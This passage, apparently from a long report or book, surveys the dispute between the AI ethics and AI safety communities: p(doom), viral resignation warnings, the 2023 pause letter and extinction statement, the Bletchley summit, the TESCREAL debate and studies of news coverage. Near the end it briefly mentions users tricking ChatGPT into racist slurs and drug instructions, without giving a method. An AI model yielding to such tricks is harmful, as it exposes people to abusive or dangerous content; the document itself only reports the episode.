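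No published study seems to have compared the reach of the AI ethics and AI safety communities on any platform. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) comes closest. Of its 172 tweets about AI from three weeks in 2019, eight concerned existential risk, seven concerned oppression and discrimination, and six concerned economic inequality. These counts are too small and too close together to rank the topics, and they don't measure who was heard.

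Larger studies address other questions. *Mapping AI Ethics Narratives* (2024) follows topics in Twitter discussion of AI ethics from 2015 to 2022. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined millions of newspaper articles and tweets with 57 interviews of AI professionals. The main moral dispute they found was whether to slow AI down or speed it up, and many members of the two communities could agree on that. They describe the study of AI discourse at scale as still "relatively small". The newest platform study, *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), measures abuse and organised action in Reddit groups hostile to AI, where many of the participants are artists and other ordinary users. Comparing the two communities would require listing members of each by their published work and recording how many people saw their posts.

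### The move to Bluesky

Such comparisons are harder now that the audience has split. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, many academics opened accounts on Bluesky, a rival service. Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, followed 276,431 academics from January 2023 to December 2024 and found that 18 percent had done so. The figure was 15.7 percent in engineering and computer science, 26.8 percent in the social sciences, and 31.3 percent in the arts and humanities. The three strongest predictors of opening an account were having tweeted about AI, about Twitter itself, and about affirmative action.

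AI ethics draws more heavily than AI safety on the social sciences and humanities, so its academic audience has probably moved to Bluesky in larger numbers. This is inferred from academics' disciplines, because Quelle and colleagues did not identify members of either community or check whether people's tweets about AI were critical. By early 2025, fewer than one in five of those who joined Bluesky had deleted their X accounts, and the rest were more active on X than colleagues who had not joined Bluesky.

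Still, different opinions are popular on the two platforms. Early in 2026 Bluesky's developers released Attie, an AI tool that helps users design their own feeds, and it soon became the second-most-blocked account on the service, according to *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026). A critic of AI can find a friendly audience on Bluesky. But when AI companies' researchers announced resignations in protest or backed a colleague's warning in 2026, they did so mainly on X, and a critic who posts only on Bluesky may miss that debate.

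### P(doom) as a badge

Much of the talk about existential risk on X revolves around "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler apparently coined the term on LessWrong in about 2009. A year later Tyler used it as a jibe, advising anyone interested in p(doom) not to consult an organisation that was raising money to prevent doom. The term became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. That December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) described it as a way "to signal your opinion" and called anyone with a high number a "doomer".

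P(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, is a flawed measure because people define it differently. They disagree about whether it covers only extinction or any permanent loss of human control, and whether it refers to this decade or to any time in the future. The answer also depends on what people do about the danger. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is 40 percent if companies keep racing and 5 percent if governments impose strict limits, and considers the two equally likely. She could honestly answer 40, 5 or the average, 22.5. The host of *Doom Debates*, an online show that puts the question to its guests, defends it as a rough way of sorting people. He says that more than a third of his guests give answers below 10 percent or above 90 percent, and that guests' views on policy often follow from their number.

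The number is useful for that purpose, but it favours people who accept the question. A researcher who considers the scenario too vague for a probability has no number to put in her profile, and she can look evasive next to someone who confidently answers 20 percent. Many people in AI ethics hold this view or would give an answer close to zero. The precision may also mislead an audience used to weather forecasts, which, unlike these estimates, can be checked against a past record.

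Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic in September 2026, as millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely discuss a 10 or 20 percent chance of an AI catastrophe.

### Viral warnings and trained creators

The panic began with a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in its first 48 hours. These counts cover different periods, and a view is not the same as a reader, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by either. Lichtenberg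 notes that more senior people had already given much the same warning. The reach of Coxon's post therefore can't be a measure of his expertise.

Colleagues vouched for Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed the warning on X and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Lichtenberg thinks the timing mattered more, because public anger about data centres had grown since the spring. He also suggests an information cascade, in which a few people repost a message early on, perhaps because an algorithm happened to show it to them. Later readers see the rising count, assume that others have judged the message credible, and repost it without judging it themselves. The final count then contains little more information than the first few reposts did. It isn't evidence against Coxon either, since a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a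 false one.

Nobody can plan a post like Coxon's, but AI safety organisations have begun to pay for steadier publicity. Akshyae Singh and Austin Chen started the Frame Fellowship, which trains people to make videos and other material about AI risk for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Singh, who grew up in India, told Transformer (*The AI safety movement needs normies*) that the field could not produce a solution that benefited him if "brown people don't have a voice". He also said that most of the public had no idea who AI safety people were.

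The first group spent eight weeks in San Francisco from January to March 2026. According to *The Frame Fellowship*, the programme offered flights, housing, a stipend and sessions with established creators such as Rob Miles. Singh's own account, *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, reports that 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, produced over 260 pieces with an estimated seven million views. That is about 27,000 views per piece, and the total is less than a tenth of what Coxon got from one post. Afterwards, 60 percent of the fellows received money or contracts from organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. A second group of 14 followed in August, as *Meet the fellows* announced.

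Mox, a San Francisco workspace and one of Frame's backers, had described videos about AI safety as "attention arbitrage", estimating that each dollar buys about 120 minutes of viewing. That is a very low price, but the estimate doesn't show how many viewers already agreed or whether anyone changed their mind. Singh was also raising money when he published his figures, and he had no comparison group to show how fast the fellows' audiences would have grown without him.

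Humanity AI's foundations fund journalism, so the safety side is not alone in paying for publicity. But a creator who takes a stipend from a movement and then contracts from its campaign groups is in a different position from a researcher whose work happens to spread. Singh next plans an "Amplifier" track, which would place creators inside AI safety organisations to promote those organisations' messages, and the creators' viewers will need to know who is paying.

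## The open letters, the Bletchley summit and the TESCREAL dispute, 2023–2024

In March 2023 the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety moved from conferences and Twitter threads to the front pages. OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable language model so far, on 14 March. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, the charity that had organised the Puerto Rico meeting, asked the industry to stop building models more powerful than GPT-4.

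### The pause letter and the authors it cited

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March but became public on the 28th. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they couldn't agree on this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outsiders would audit compliance. The institute gave its reasons as four questions, asking whether we should let machine propaganda flood our information channels, automate even fulfilling jobs, develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, or risk losing control of our civilisation.

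Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, signed the letter, as did Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about language models, also signed, which suggests that the signatories did not all share the same forecast. The letter had more than 1,000 names on 29 March (Hendrix, 2023, *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*), and the total later passed 31,000. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, some early names were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, and the institute began to verify signatures.

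The institute's first footnote supports the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The first work listed is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper at the centre of Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. The paper had warned readers not to mistake fluent text for understanding, so the institute was citing it in support of a premise its authors rejected. Margaret Mitchell, one of those authors, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

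On 31 March, the four named authors replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with several of the institute's recommendations but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because it directs blame at the software instead of the companies that build it and are responsible for what it does. They also rejected the idea that society must "adapt" to AI, since companies choose what to build and laws can change those choices.

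| Demand | Future of Life Institute | Gebru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause on the largest models | Yes | No |
| Ways to identify AI-generated media | Yes | Yes |
| Makers answer for the harm their systems do | Yes | Yes |
| Companies disclose training data | Not requested | Yes |
| Affected workers, artists and migrants help decide | Not requested | Yes |

The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Gebru and colleagues exaggerated when they wrote that the institute had addressed none of the ongoing harms, since it had raised propaganda and proposed watermarks for synthetic media. They were right about labour and data, because the institute did not mention the people whom companies pay to filter a chatbot's output or the artists whose pictures trained image generators. The pause it proposed would also have left every existing product on sale. The Future of Life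 Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published the same day as the reply, stated this explicitly, presumably to reassure readers who feared a ban on AI. It also confirmed to people already harmed by existing systems that the letter was not about their problems.

No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Bristow and colleagues credit this exchange with making the tension between the communities more widely known.

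### Twenty-two words on extinction

In early May Geoffrey Hinton, another of the Turing Award winners for deep learning, left Google and began warning about the technology he helped create. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that the public should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to risks that experts had been describing for years.

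On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). They included Hinton and Bengio, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the pause letter. No leaders from Meta signed, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

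The organisers deliberately kept the sentence short. In the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, they write that experts can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they want to create "common knowledge" of how many share it. A scientist who worries in private may stay quiet for fear of looking foolish, but she risks less by speaking once she knows that her colleagues have also seen Hinton's name on the list. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on an effective altruism forum, expresses the hope of moving the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions considered respectable.

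Several signatories were hard to place in either camp. Marian Croak ran Google's centre for responsible AI and had taken charge of Gebru's former team. Atoosa Kasirzadeh would later argue that everyday harms can accumulate into an existential catastrophe. Bill McKibben was famous for campaigning on climate change, a present danger. In the press release, the organisers also called it "crucial" to address the harm that AI was already doing, but the one-sentence statement that newspapers printed did not mention this harm.

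Unlike the pause letter, the statement did not commit its signatories to anything, and several executives who signed it continued to build larger models. Critics concluded that talk of extinction was good for business because it made the companies' products seem very powerful. Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, calling the danger "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". A commercial motive is plausible for some executives but fits the academics poorly, since Russell and the climate scientists who signed had no model to sell. Bristow and colleagues point out that companies can exploit a story about uncontrollable AI for profit whether or not it is true.

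### Nature's editorial and the low bar

*Nature* took the critics' side at the end of June in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argued that it lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the conversation. They wanted the British government to invite researchers who study AI's harms, and people from communities at risk from those harms, to the summit it was planning.

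The economist Tyler Cowen, who wants AI to advance quickly, complained in Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) that *Nature*'s editors had dismissed the danger "without engagement". For once, he sided with the people he called doomsters.

Huw Price, the philosopher from Cambridge's existential-risk centre, wrote the fullest reply. He drafted it that July with the historian Matthew Connelly as Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, and published a longer version alone the next year. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues from a rule of safety engineering: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone may ignore it. One can write the rule as an inequality. A precaution is worth taking if

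p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L

where p is the amount by which the precaution lowers the chance of disaster, L is the loss if disaster happens, and C is the cost of the precaution. As L grows, the bar C/L falls. An emergency room admits many people with harmless chest pains because missing one heart attack is so costly. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free because it considers convicting the innocent worse.

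Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at the company that supplied the rubber seals in its booster rockets warned that the seals could fail in cold weather and argued for hours against launching on a freezing morning in January 1986. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, but when the physicist Richard Feynman asked the agency's engineers, they put the actual risk nearer one in 100.

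Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude safety standard for AI, where eight billion lives are at stake. Aviation has about three serious accidents a year among 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one per ten million flights. Airlines still have accidents at that rate because they make some 36 million flights a year. The comparison is incomplete because Price doesn't specify whether the limit for AI should apply to each new model, each year or the whole future.

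He answers two objections. The first is that nobody has solid probabilities for AI. He replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that people who must decide have to use whatever estimates they can get. The second is that the rule would let any wild prophecy stop any activity, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. He replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny.

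Price is persuasive about what the editors owed their readers. They called a view held by some of the field's leading scientists "fearmongering". To justify that, they would have had to argue that the danger was remote, and Price doubts they had the expertise to do so. But his rule doesn't answer their political argument. If warnings about godlike machines lead governments to race to build them, the warnings do harm and could even make catastrophe more likely. Price would need to show that talking about the danger reduces it.

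The two sides were also easier to tell apart in the shuttle case than they are in AI. The engineers who foresaw the accident wanted to delay the launch, while the managers wanted to go ahead. In 2023, three chief executives of AI companies both signed the warning and kept developing the technology.

### The Bletchley summit

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the May statement to the European Parliament in September. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in October but added that people did not need to lose sleep over the danger yet.

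Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. His government limited it to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at or beyond the level of the best then available. On the first day, participants discussed four kinds of risk at round tables:

- People misusing the models, for instance in biological or cyber attacks.
- Unpredictable leaps in what the models could do.
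- Loss of human control over them.
- The effects of building them into society, including bias, crime, disruption of elections and wider global inequality.

Most of the AI ethics agenda thus had to fit into one discussion out of four. Harm from simpler software, such as the scoring formula in COMPAS, fell outside the summit because such software isn't frontier AI.

The government invited around 100 people. Ministers from the United States, China and the European Union sat with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The guest list included the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, as well as the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. So the organisers did invite researchers who study present-day harms, as *Nature* had asked, but they gave much less room to people the technology had harmed, whom *Nature*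 had also mentioned.

More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, human rights groups and researchers, made this complaint in an open letter to Sunak two days before the summit. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter. The signatories called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wrote that the government had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI while giving a few large companies influence over the rules. Their examples included people losing their jobs because of an algorithm and lenders unfairly profiling people because of their identity or postcode.

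The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, made a similar point in a speech in London on the summit's first day. She asked whether it is not existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm cancels his health insurance. She was deliberately stretching the term "existential", which in this debate refers to the fate of humanity, and this put the ethics community's case on the evening news.

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and also mentioned fairness, bias, privacy and human rights. The safety community had chosen the summit's subject, but its critics had influenced the declaration's wording. In practice, the summit did more for safety than for ethics, because Britain used it to launch a government institute for testing advanced models, while the passages on bias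 and privacy came with no new body to act on them. American policy gave more equal weight to the two. President Biden's executive order of 30 October required developers of the largest models to report safety tests and directed agencies to tackle discrimination by algorithms in housing, benefits and criminal justice.

### Fellows in Washington

Two weeks before that order, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers across Washington. It funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology specialists working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some Horizon fellows worked for senators drafting AI legislation. Critics told Bordelon that the network drew lawmakers' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from present-day harms. They also suspected that the licensing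 rules some safety advocates favoured would protect established companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, with which Open Philanthropy had ties.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the fellows were there to promote an agenda. Horizon said it chose people for their knowledge, took no policy positions and left fellows to work for their host offices. Its defenders added that very few congressional staff understood AI and that privately funded fellowships were an old way of finding people who did. Both points are true, and in December Bordelon reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were also helping to fund AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

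Other funders do the same, but that shows only that the practice is common. A funder can have influence without giving orders, because it can pay for a programme that attracts people who already share its concerns. A senator with one AI specialist on staff will hear a great deal from that person. Measuring how much the fellows mattered would require comparing the bills and hearings of offices that had them with those of similar offices that didn't. Bordelon documented who paid and where the fellows worked, which is enough to justify telling voters about it.

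In March 2024 Politico reported that the Future of Life Institute had received cryptocurrency worth some $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of Ethereum. Critics of the pause letter had concentrated on the Musk Foundation, which gave about $4.2 million in 2021, roughly 1/160 of Buterin's gift. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a reading list from DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, directs readers to the Politico story.

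### The seven ideologies

In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru and her co-authors called longtermism "a dangerous ideology". Gebru was already working on a paper about the ideology's origins with Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. Torres introduced the argument to a general audience in June 2023 in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle", appeared in *First Monday* in April 2024. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for seven overlapping movements. The dates below come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic digest of the paper.

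| Movement | Beginnings | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Word 1957, movement late 1980s | People should use technology to become smarter, longer-lived "posthumans" |
| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence and order can grow without limit through technology and free markets |
| Singularitarianism | 1991 | Self-improving AI will bring an abrupt break in human history |
| Cosmism | 2010 | Our descendants, including minds in computers, should spread through the universe and remake it |
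| Rationalism | 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better, above all about AI |
| Effective altruism | 2011 | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Late 2010s | Improving the far future is a key moral priority |

Gebru and Torres trace all seven TESCREAL ideologies to eugenics, the project of improving the human stock by controlling who has children. Francis Galton named it in 1883, and from 1909 to 1979 California forcibly sterilised people it considered unfit. According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres's paper divides this history into two waves. The first relied on controlling reproduction over generations. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvement within a single generation, through personal choice.

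Transhumanism links the two. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. The Extropians formed the first modern transhumanist group, and Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were both on their mailing list. In 1996 Bostrom sent the list a racist email about Black people's intelligence. He apologised for it in 2023, though Torres objects that he did not retract the claim about race and intelligence. Bostrom has also listed, as a possible existential risk, that less intellectual people will have more children until humanity becomes "less brainy". Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scheme for rating members of the movement that deducted points for an IQ below 120.

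The paper's thesis, as DAIR puts it, is that the values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from the eugenics tradition, and so the racism, classism and ableism of the eugenicists remain widespread among the people making that effort. In this account, hopes of paradise and fears of extinction both make AGI seem the most important thing in the world, so that the "right" people must build it first, and a company trying to build it can present itself as a safety organisation.

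*Whose Safety?* (2026) still relies on this argument and adds that the humanity these movements promise to save does not include Black people.

### Descent and motive

Gebru and Torres make one claim about where a set of ideas came from and another about why companies are building AGI now, and a reader can accept either one without the other.

The historical evidence is good for the line from Huxley through the Extropians to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which rests on named people, letters and memberships. It is weaker for effective altruism, whose founders were mainly concerned with global poverty and whose leaders turned to the far future later. Cosmism hardly needs its own letter in the acronym. Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with roots in effective altruism, calls it a near-synonym for Extropianism.

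Even a fully accurate history of the movements' descent from eugenics would not establish what their members believe today. DAIR's reading list also recommends an article on how eugenics shaped statistics. Galton gave statisticians correlation and regression, and his followers developed many of their other methods. Researchers who audit products for racial bias use these tools, but that does not make *Gender Shades* a work of eugenics. Gebru and Torres therefore need evidence that the old attitudes survive, and they offer the emails, Bostrom's remarks on fertility and the movements' preoccupation with IQ. These show that some leading figures held ugly views or were careless about them, but not how common the views are among several thousand effective altruists or among engineers at Google. Jaiswal reports that the paper draws on texts by leading figures, investigative journalism and earlier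 histories, all of which over-represent prominent people who made quotable remarks.

The evidence about motives is strongest for the early years. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, won over the investor Peter Thiel after a conference on the Singularity in 2010. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also backed DeepMind early. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, including $500 million from companies owned by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried. Without these believers, the race to build AGI might have started later or with different companies.

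It is easier to explain why the race continued by pointing to money. Torres concedes in Truthdig that Microsoft and Google "are of course driven by the profit motive", but maintains that the ideologies are no less integral to the story. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, written by critics of the industry, cites an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Meta spent billions on large models even though its chief AI scientist ridiculed existential risk and its leaders did not sign the extinction statement. If a company with so little concern about existential risk is in the same race, the ideology can't be necessary for taking part.

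The TESCREAL label is also loosely defined. In the Truthdig article, Torres first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and later as anyone "linked to more than one". A nurse who gives a tenth of her salary to buy malaria nets and reads LessWrong would meet only the second definition. When Bengio cited Bostrom in a May 2023 piece about rogue AI, Gebru tweeted that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, as People of Color in Tech (2023) reported. The citation is poor evidence that Bengio shared the bundle's aims, such as colonising space.

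Brennan grants that the TESCREAL concept has some use. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant. The mistake is to treat everyone who accepts one of the assumptions as a believer in the whole programme. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but do not want to become posthuman.

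Torres and Brennan disagree most sharply over whether these beliefs are dangerous. Torres argues that someone who expects trillions of happy future people could justify almost any sacrifice now, and cites Yudkowsky, who was asked how many people may die to prevent AGI and replied that enough must survive to rebuild, so that humanity could still reach the stars one day. He also supported an international ban enforced, if necessary, by air strikes on data centres, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan replies that states have weighed such risks since 1945, and that Torres, who also favours a moratorium on AI research, never explains how to enforce one without threatening force.

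Brennan adds that longtermists rarely act on their extreme thought experiments. Large funders also spend on present-day causes, and philosophers in the movement treat arguments for sacrificing people for a tiny chance of a huge benefit as paradoxes to solve. This fairly describes most members, but it is less reassuring about Yudkowsky, whose answer was about policy rather than a thought experiment.

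Brennan writes mostly about Torres's popular articles and says little about the *First Monday* paper, whose most practical argument does not depend on history. Engineers test a bridge or a medicine against a defined purpose, but Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do anything for anyone, because there is no complete list of what it should and should not do. They point to Galactica, which Meta offered for summarising papers and solving mathematical problems, among other uses. Meta withdrew it after three days in public in 2022 because users had obtained authoritative-sounding nonsense, some of it antisemitic. Many safety researchers also doubt that anyone can verify how a very general system will behave in situations its makers did not foresee. As a remedy, Gebru and Torres want developers to return to systems with a narrow, stated purpose, while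 much of the safety community has tried to make general systems trustworthy.

### What safety advocates said about AI ethics

Häggström thought it absurd to group safety researchers with accelerationists, but after reading Torres he saw some basis for it. The heads of the leading companies signed the extinction statement and kept racing to develop AI. Until about 2022, proposing to slow AI down was close to taboo among safety researchers, who feared being called Luddites. Torres infers that even those who now want a slowdown would rejoin the race as soon as they believed they could control the result. Some of them might, but someone who refuses to build a machine until it is safe still acts differently from someone who builds it now, and a regulator could work with the person who waits.

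Häggström objects partly to the paper's tone, and he calls its method "grievance archaeology". He also accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting a quotation from Hinton. Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that digital intelligence replacing people was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström writes that Gebru and Torres left out the second remark, which makes Hinton look indifferent to discrimination. Hinton still treats discrimination as the less serious threat in the full quotation.

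Other remarks from the safety side were blunter. Asked in 2023 about present-day harms such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once we are all extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true of every human concern, so it doesn't help decide how to divide a budget while we are alive. Bristow and colleagues record the ethics community's accusation that elites dwell on extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first".

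Häggström says that ethicists seldom explain why the arguments for existential risk fail, and that the explanations they do give tend to "disintegrate upon closer inspection". His example is his own debate with the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum, so he is not a neutral judge of it. He suggests that many ethicists began by joking about the *Terminator* films to sound sensible, and repeated the joke until they believed it. He notes that comparisons with science fiction prove little, since a moon landing would have sounded like fiction in 1920. He also repeats a report by the safety researcher Andrew Critch that a small share of AI professionals think the world would be fairer if AI killed everyone. Critch was recalling conversations, not reporting a survey, and did not say that these people worked in AI ethics.

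Conciliatory voices got less attention. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), a *Time* article written from the safety side, Brauner and Chan argued that fear of catastrophe was no reason to stop discussing present harms. The blogger Scott Alexander had proposed an alliance between the two sides in December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Users were already tricking it into producing racist slurs and instructions for cooking methamphetamine. Alexander argued that people who wanted less racist AI and people who wanted AI not to kill them had the same problem, because the companies did not know how to control their own systems.

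Alexander's example is a good reason for the two communities to work together on how models behave. But it leaves out the workers who helped build the filters those users were evading, and making the chatbot perfectly obedient would not have raised those workers' pay. In January 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI.

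## What the press reports, what researchers fear, and whether one worry displaces another, 2023–2025

Journalists brought the data labellers in Kenya into the news by investigating how OpenAI had built its filters, but most news about AI begins with a company. In 2018 researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, found that nearly 60 percent of British articles about AI followed from an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources in that coverage came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, according to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

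In 2023, *Nature*'s editors complained that doomsday talk was pushing out discussion of present-day harms, as if the two competed for the same attention. Judging by the British figures, company news may leave little room for either.

### Whom journalists quote

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, studied a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 percent worked for commercial technology companies. Of all the people mentioned, 61 percent worked in the industry and 3.5 percent in civil society, which includes charities and campaign groups. The British and American figures don't show a trend, because they come from different countries and counting methods.

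Barakat also looked at how reporters used the word "expert". Their experts on what a technology could do were usually company insiders. One article called a professor at Berkeley an "outside expert". Another named industry figures but referred to their critics only as "civil society groups and academics". After a judge dismissed X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies hate speech on the platform, the newspaper quoted the center's chief executive on the right to do research and then moved on to Elon Musk's other lawsuits.

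A reporter writing about a new product has to quote the company that makes it, so some imbalance is unavoidable. Barakat, who works for a public-interest research firm, doesn't say what a fair share would be. One newspaper over three months is also limited evidence for her suggestion that other mainstream outlets probably do the same. Older research found similar patterns, though. Nielsen cites a Canadian team that found "very few critical voices" in the established press, and a review of 30 studies that mostly found favourable coverage with an economic slant.

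João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, and concluded that reporters had not simply hyped the technology. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the newspapers showed governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over AI, and often compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change. But they also presented its arrival as inevitable. Magalhães thinks presenting AI as inevitable served the large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist AI altogether.

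None of this research sorted speakers into AI ethics and AI safety, and a person's employer doesn't reliably show which community they belong to. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google dismissed in 2021, now works for the AI company Hugging Face and would count as an industry voice, as would the head of Anthropic warning about extinction. Industry's large share of quotations leaves less room for independent researchers in both communities, but it doesn't affect their concerns equally. Several chief executives have signed a statement that AI could wipe out humanity, so a reporter who quotes them amplifies the safety community's main worry, while few chief executives volunteer that their products discriminate.

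### Which risks reach the news

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, counted risks instead of speakers. They collected 31,252 articles about AI that news sites in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had a language model, GPT-4o, pick out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarise the harmful effects and sort each into one of seven categories. They checked 50 articles by hand and found the summaries sound for 48. The final sample contained 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles.

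The table covers four of the seven kinds of harm and gives the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each one. One article can count in several rows.

| Kind of harm | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 28.9 | 25.1 | 44.6 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 32.5 |
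| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| Misinformation | 19.5 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 18.9 |

Existential risk belongs to a fifth category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20.0 percent of American articles. This category and the one most central to AI ethics received almost the same coverage, and both came well behind jobs, inequality and the environment. Extinction alone must have received less than 20 percent, because the category also covers ordinary malfunctions, such as chatbots with weak safeguards.

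These numbers suggest that doomsday stories had not taken over the news. But they measure how often a risk appeared, not how prominently, so a front-page interview with Geoffrey Hinton counts the same as a paragraph near the end of a business story. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so their sample is weak evidence about newspapers like the one Barakat studied.

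Outlets also disagreed about who the victims were, which the totals don't show. American outlets that a media-rating site classed as right-wing mentioned discrimination and toxicity in 36.1 percent of their articles, compared with 24.9 percent for left-wing outlets. The right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and on Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her because of a faulty face match. On safety, right-wing outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets wrote about safeguards that users could easily break.

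### What researchers worry about most

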